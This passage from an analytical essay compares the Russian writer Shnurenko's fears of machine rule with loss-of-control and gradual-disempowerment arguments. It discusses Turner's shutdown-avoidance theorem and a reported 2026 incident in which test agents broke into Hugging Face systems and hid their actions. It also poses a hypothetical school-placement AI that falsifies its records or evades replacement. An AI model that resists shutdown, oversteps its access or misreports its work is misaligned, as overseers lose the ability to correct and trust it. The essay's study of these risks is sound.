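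Someone who accepts that people and machines are alike could conclude that machines deserve more consideration, rather than that people deserve less. Belief in the soul has also done little to restrain rulers. Slave owners who baptised their slaves, for example, did not doubt that the slaves had inner lives, but still kept them enslaved.

### Rule by a machine without a mind

The article also explains why Shnurenko fears machine rule even though he calls strong AI impossible in principle. He writes that equating robots with people is the same as equating people with robots. A machine doesn't have to reach the human level if people come to think of themselves, and to live, as something lower. It can then govern them as a timetable governs a factory, because everyone follows it.

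Shnurenko also thinks that people who expect consciousness to emerge from any sufficiently complex system will welcome a "superconsciousness" when somebody presents them with one. They might obey it even if, as he believes, there is no mind behind it. That is why he objects so strongly to those who say that machines are bound to take over, and suspects them of wanting it.

He is sometimes right, since a company that tells a government its product is inevitable has an interest in being believed. But many people who forecast machine rule are trying to prevent it, and Shnurenko makes such forecasts himself. His belief that the future is open is also hard to reconcile with his claim that a Leviathan already directs events. The two are compatible only if the Leviathan's control is incomplete, which is a more modest claim than the one he makes in the interview.

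### His expectations, four years later

The March 2022 interview also covers where the technology is heading, including metaverses, driverless cars, military AI and Russian systems. Metaverses are shared virtual worlds that people usually enter through a headset. They were the industry's favourite idea at the time, and Facebook had renamed itself Meta five months earlier. In the preface, Shnurenko had already imagined life growing more and more virtual until people change places with film characters.

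Meta, one of the most powerful companies on Shnurenko's list, spent years trying to make people want virtual reality and has so far failed. It lost tens of billions of dollars on its virtual-reality division, and in early 2026 it cut staff there while putting more money into AI and smart glasses. This is a problem for his theory that such companies steer what people want.

Driverless cars have done better. Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and Baidu runs a similar service in China, but these cars are still a tiny part of the world's traffic.

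His fears have proved most accurate in military AI. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine. People steer most of them, but some carry software that follows the target over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, a person still gave each order but decided almost nothing. Shnurenko's account of people handing over responsibility describes this well, and it can happen even when the system has no mind of its own.

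Russia is not quite the pure supplier of raw data that Shnurenko described in 2020, since Sberbank and the search company Yandex both released chatbots in 2023. But sanctions have cut it off from the best chips, and its models trail those of the United States and China. The dependence he complained of has partly moved from California to China. "The Demon Within" has a section called "Russia invests in Chinese artificial intelligence", and at the end of 2024 President Putin told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

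His more general forecast, that AI would play a key role in the coming era, has come true. AI systems now hold long conversations, write working software and carry out research tasks with little help. If his "barrier of meaning" was supposed to limit what programs could do with language, they have passed most of it. These abilities don't refute his view that strong AI is impossible, which concerns minds, but they make it less reassuring, because they show that machines need not stay clumsy even if he is right.

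Shnurenko has made no known statement on strong AI or regulation after 2022. A more recent author page from his publisher, Iztok-Zapad, mentions his interest in decentralisation and "human-centered AI" and his warnings against technological determinism. This suggests that his views have not changed greatly, but these are the publisher's words.

### Bans, rules and networks

Shnurenko wants bans on AI like those on human cloning, rules stronger than the European Union's data protection law, and decentralised networks. The cloning bans are an encouraging example, since many countries have them and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But AI would be harder to ban, because it makes a great deal of money and anyone can copy a program, whereas few companies would have made money from cloning people and a cloned child would be hard to hide. A ban on AI that steers people would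 also be harder to define than a ban on cloning babies.

The European data law, in force since 2018, already gives people some protection against decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It does little about feeds, which involve no formal decision. Europe has since gone further, roughly in the direction Shnurenko wanted. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. The AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause people serious harm.

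Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, was discussing a similar law in April 2025, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). The draft would ban AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and make developers liable for harm. One deputy, Andrei Svintsov, wanted to begin with compulsory labels on AI-made content, but labels would do little for someone whose feed consists of genuine but carefully chosen posts. Governments also tend to exempt themselves from such laws. The European act, for example, does not apply to military uses, where Shnurenko's fears have come closest to being realised.

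A developer can also avoid a national ban by moving to another country. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that Sergei Kuznetsov, head of the data analysis and AI department at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, considers the threats from AI real but thinks effective international control would be extremely hard to set up.

Shnurenko dismisses conferences on AI ethics as theatre, which fits his view that criticism mostly helps the system find and repair its weak points. Some insiders have made a similar complaint. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, said in 2019 that the group had only four ethicists and that industry had weakened the text. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the final version dropped the phrase.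 He called the result "ethics washing". But the talk was only partly theatre, because one of those red lines was social scoring, which the AI Act banned in 2024.

Decentralised networks are his most practical idea, because people can use them without waiting for a government. On Mastodon, thousands of independent operators run servers that exchange messages, and no single company ranks everybody's posts. Bluesky, which has tens of millions of accounts, lets users choose among ranking systems that other people have written, a choice that users of an ordinary feed don't get. But most people have stayed where their friends are, and Facebook still has about three billion users.

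His remedies also conflict with each other. A ban needs an authority that can find and punish whoever breaks it, but a decentralised network has no central operator to punish. If anyone can run a server, someone can run one that manipulates its users. To police every server, a state would have to watch the whole network, which would make it much like the Leviathan he wants to get rid of.

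## How his argument compares with loss of control and gradual disempowerment

A state that policed every server would need AI to do the monitoring, and would then have to keep that AI under control. Shnurenko says little about whether it could. The loss-of-control argument is about machines that act against the wishes of the people who built them. According to the newer argument about gradual disempowerment, people could lose their influence even if every machine followed its instructions.

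### Loss of control

The British computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the loss-of-control argument its best-known modern form in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell objected that nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever that is. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, even without malice or fear of death. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. Russell wanted machines that are unsure what people want and therefore keep asking.

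Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a darker view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well but do not write its goals, so it may end up pursuing something they did not intend, which shows only when it becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine much smarter than people to kill everyone as a side effect of using the world for its own ends. They want an international halt to the research.

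The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must have put them somewhere with the access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some take the possibility of human extinction seriously, while others think that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

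One serious objection concerns the step from having a goal to resisting the off switch. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned that step into a theorem, and a simplified case shows how it works. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps n other outcomes open. If the value of each outcome to the machine is an independent random draw from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so

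P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

With 99 outcomes open, the machine does better to stay on in 99% of cases. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have objected that this result depends entirely on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and they may manage to train a machine that gives high priority to shutting down when asked.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concedes the point and starts instead from the sets of options a system has. If one system can do everything another can and more, it will do at least as well at any goal. This is true, but it shows only that extra options don't hurt a system, which might still not fight to get them.

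A better reply is that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As recently as February, the Safety Report had judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concludes that all three conditions were present in a real system. The panel thinks that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

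The incident is strong evidence that unintended goals can cause harm outside a laboratory, and it doesn't depend on Turner's theorem. It is weaker evidence for catastrophe. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, and the panel's default reading is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so its finding is not fully independent of the report.

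### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its output for more than a century. A government needs taxpayers, clerks, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits how much damage it can do before it dies out with them.

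AI could remove that need. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, wages disappear, and so does most people's power as customers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies starts to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their earnings. Songs, news and political ideas can spread from machine to machine. And where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

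Losses in one area then make the others worse. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying and on winning over the public, which brings looser rules and more money. Attempts to help can backfire. If a government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable for a long time while losing any say in what happens. At the extreme, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food because machines put these to more profitable use.

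Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it and without any single AI disobeying. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how it might happen in an office. Once automated systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so a sensible manager cuts it.

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most developed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as driving change and society as passively carried along. They describe only feedback that makes things worse, and the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have argued about new technologies, organised against them and sometimes turned them back. Jedlička borrows an image from the military historian Alex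 Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could set off major conflict well before AI takes over most work.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that people may well notice but still fail to coordinate, because anyone who holds back loses ground to those who don't. For example, a country that keeps humans in charge of its economy and army may fall behind one that hands both to machines. They also doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check, because their influence on one another can just as easily do harm.

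Much of the disagreement is about timing. The English pupils who overturned the grading formula in 2020 succeeded because ministers needed their goodwill and their parents' votes. Jedlička is right that people with that kind of leverage often use it. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a later period, when a government could ignore such a protest with little risk to itself. Jedlička's objection is powerful if people resist while firms still need workers and armies still need soldiers, but much weaker if they stay content until after that.

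### The three arguments side by side

English-language sources differ on where loss of control ends and gradual disempowerment begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, while the Safety Report treats that case separately and focuses on systems that actively undermine oversight. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many systems together. The table uses "loss of control" in the Safety Report's narrower sense.

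| | Shnurenko | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Predict and sort people well enough to steer them | Plan, deceive and evade oversight | Do most human work better or more cheaply |
| Whether anyone intends it | Owners and technocrats do, though he wavers | The developers do not | Nobody needs to |
| Whether people consent | Yes, often without realising what they give up | No | Mostly, one small decision at a time |
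| What carries the change | Distraction, comfort and fear of deciding | Goals that nobody meant to train | Competition between firms and between states |
| What evidence would count | People who cannot choose differently even after they learn how a system steers them | AI that resists correction outside a test | A falling human share of income, decisions and political influence |
| Remedy | Bans, strict rules, decentralised networks | Better training, monitoring, limited access, or a halt | Measuring human influence, taxing AI, stronger democracy, agreements between countries |

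Shnurenko's argument is closer to gradual disempowerment than to loss of control. He expects a slow process that people go along with because it is convenient, and that does not require superintelligence. His argument also assumes less capable technology than Kulveit and colleagues' does. Theirs depends on AI that can replace human thinking across most of the economy, while he was describing feeds, loudspeakers and sorting software that already existed in 2020.

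Kulveit and colleagues also agree with Shnurenko that an automated economy may not need so many people. He took this as a sign that somebody was regulating the population. They conclude only that people whom nobody needs have little bargaining power, which follows much more directly and doesn't require a hidden plan.

Shnurenko's argument differs from gradual disempowerment most obviously over intent. Kulveit and colleagues' account could be true even if Shnurenko were wrong about BlackRock and the technocratic elite, because a firm run by decent people would face the same pressure to automate. They don't rule out concentrated power, but they think owners could lose out too. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

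The arguments about loss of control and gradual disempowerment also don't depend on his philosophy of mind. The Safety Report defines a system's dangerous capabilities only by its observable behaviour, whether or not it has experiences. A company can replace an accountant with software without taking a view on whether the accountant is conscious. Shnurenko would answer that people who regard each other as information processors will put up less resistance, but competition would push firms towards automation whatever people believed about the mind.

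The most important difference is the order of events. Shnurenko starts with a change in the person, which then lets institutions slip out of human control. In the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a person can keep sound judgment and still lose influence because nobody needs their work, taxes or cooperation. They also describe AI entertainment and propaganda strong enough to override people's judgment, which is close to the "hacked human", but as one of the more extreme results of the process.

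Some researchers have tried to connect AI's effects on individuals with its effects on society. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of chatbot conversations found severe cases to be rare, suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even when the human members have stopped exercising their own values. More and more important work would then drift away from what people care about. The Safety Report considers a similar path, from many individuals with weaker judgment to weaker institutions, and calls it highly speculative. That description also fits Shnurenko's version for now. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is closer to his approach because it focuses on what humans cannot do rather than on what AI can do. Its examples include curated online content that shapes how people see the world, which it treats as damage to a society's ability to perceive what is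 happening.

### A ministry that places pupils

Suppose a ministry lets an AI system choose each pupil's school, subjects and years of study, and tells it to maximise the share of pupils in work at 25.

Someone worried about loss of control would first look at the system's target. The system might meet it by steering children into dull jobs that are easy to get. It might also have learned the wrong goal from its data. In an experiment described in the Safety Report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A placement system could likewise keep steering children into bookkeeping after the jobs had gone. The ministry could correct these faults as long as it noticed them and could switch the system off. Loss of control would begin if the system falsified the employment figures to protect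 its score, or evaded attempts to replace it. An auditor should therefore check what the system can access, and above all whether it can alter the records the ministry uses to judge it.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if the system works perfectly. It places pupils well, so the ministry lets its placement officers go, and after twenty years nobody there can do the job by hand. Meanwhile, the reasons for having schools are changing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states built mass education partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also expect firms and families to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. Five more years of mathematics for a girl with no job waiting would then do little for employment, so a system designed to maximise employment would be working correctly if it didn't offer them. Her parents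 could still vote against the government, but it would no longer need their taxes to pay for the schools.

Shnurenko would look at the children before the budget. His future stoker grows up on recommendations and comes to want what the system has chosen for him. His parents are relieved that they didn't have to decide. The officials see nothing wrong because they are hacked as well, and the technocrats above them get a population that is easy to manage. This account explains why nobody complains, which the others leave out. It also makes the strongest claim, since the system must shape the boy's wishes as well as his timetable.

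Many governments would try to reassure people by having an official approve each placement, but this may not help much. The Safety Report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Correcting mistakes would also take extra effort for an official with 400 files to review.

The ministry could have all three problems at once, and solving one would not solve the others. An off switch is of little use if nobody remembers how to place pupils without the system. Rehiring the placement officers would fix that, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power families had when the economy needed their children. It also wouldn't help a boy whose ambitions came from his feed.

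### Harari and the word "hacked"

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari also speaks of hacking humans, and Shnurenko cites him critically. At the World Economic Forum in January 2020, Harari presented a mock formula, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. He had explained the idea more simply in a conversation with *WIRED* magazine, reprinted in ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*. In his example, a mother knows more about her two-year-old than the child does, and the child gradually catches up. Then a company or government comes along that knows much more about the child than the mother does.

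Harari's hacker therefore has to know the victim extremely well, while Shnurenko's can know less, because isolation, distraction and comfort work on almost anyone.

Harari has since shifted his warnings from the hacking of individuals to the hacking of institutions. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, his April 2023 essay for *The Economist*, points to AI's new command of language, which he regards as the operating system of civilisation. At Davos in 2026, according to ForkLog's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Threat to Language, Religion, and Law*, he argued that AI will take over whatever consists of words, including the law. He insists that AI is an agent, not a tool. Shnurenko mostly describes an industry with owners, so for him the important question about an AI lawyer would be who sells it. The two disagree less about minds than it might seem, because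 Harari has long argued that a machine can be highly intelligent without being conscious.

In August 2026 *The Economist* interviewed Harari about Elon Musk's prediction that AI will far surpass human intelligence within ten years and that people will hardly keep control of it. The Ukrainian site Internetua reported that Harari found this quite likely on current trends, but not inevitable if governments act now. He added that talk of inevitability often comes from the heads of AI companies and relieves them of responsibility. A second account, cnyes' *尤瓦爾·赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026) (Yuval Harari: We Are Actively Handing the Keys to AI), lists finance, relationships and civilisation's big decisions among the things AI would control.

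Harari's forecast is a historian's judgment without a stated probability, and deserves no more weight than that. Shnurenko made the same point about inevitability in 2020, and it fits Jedlička's account of predictions that change what people do. But Harari makes it more consistently, because he holds that people are still in control in 2026 and can choose what to do next, and that no Leviathan is already directing events.

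Harari was using the phrase before Shnurenko wrote "The Hacked Human", but no known source shows that Shnurenko took it from him. There is also no sign that Shnurenko influenced the English-language debate. In their survey of earlier work, Kulveit and colleagues discuss Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, among others, but not Shnurenko.

The Russian press has begun to cover similar ideas. In October 2026 Anastasia Ivannikova reported in *Argumenty i Fakty* on researchers who warn that society may come to depend on machines while states listen to their citizens less and less. A month later Viktor Krestyaninov published an article in the weekly *Argumenty Nedeli* headlined "How people will hand power to AI themselves" (translated from Russian). He introduced the gradual takeover as a subject popular among Western scientists and technology businessmen. Shnurenko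 had published his own version in Russian five years earlier.
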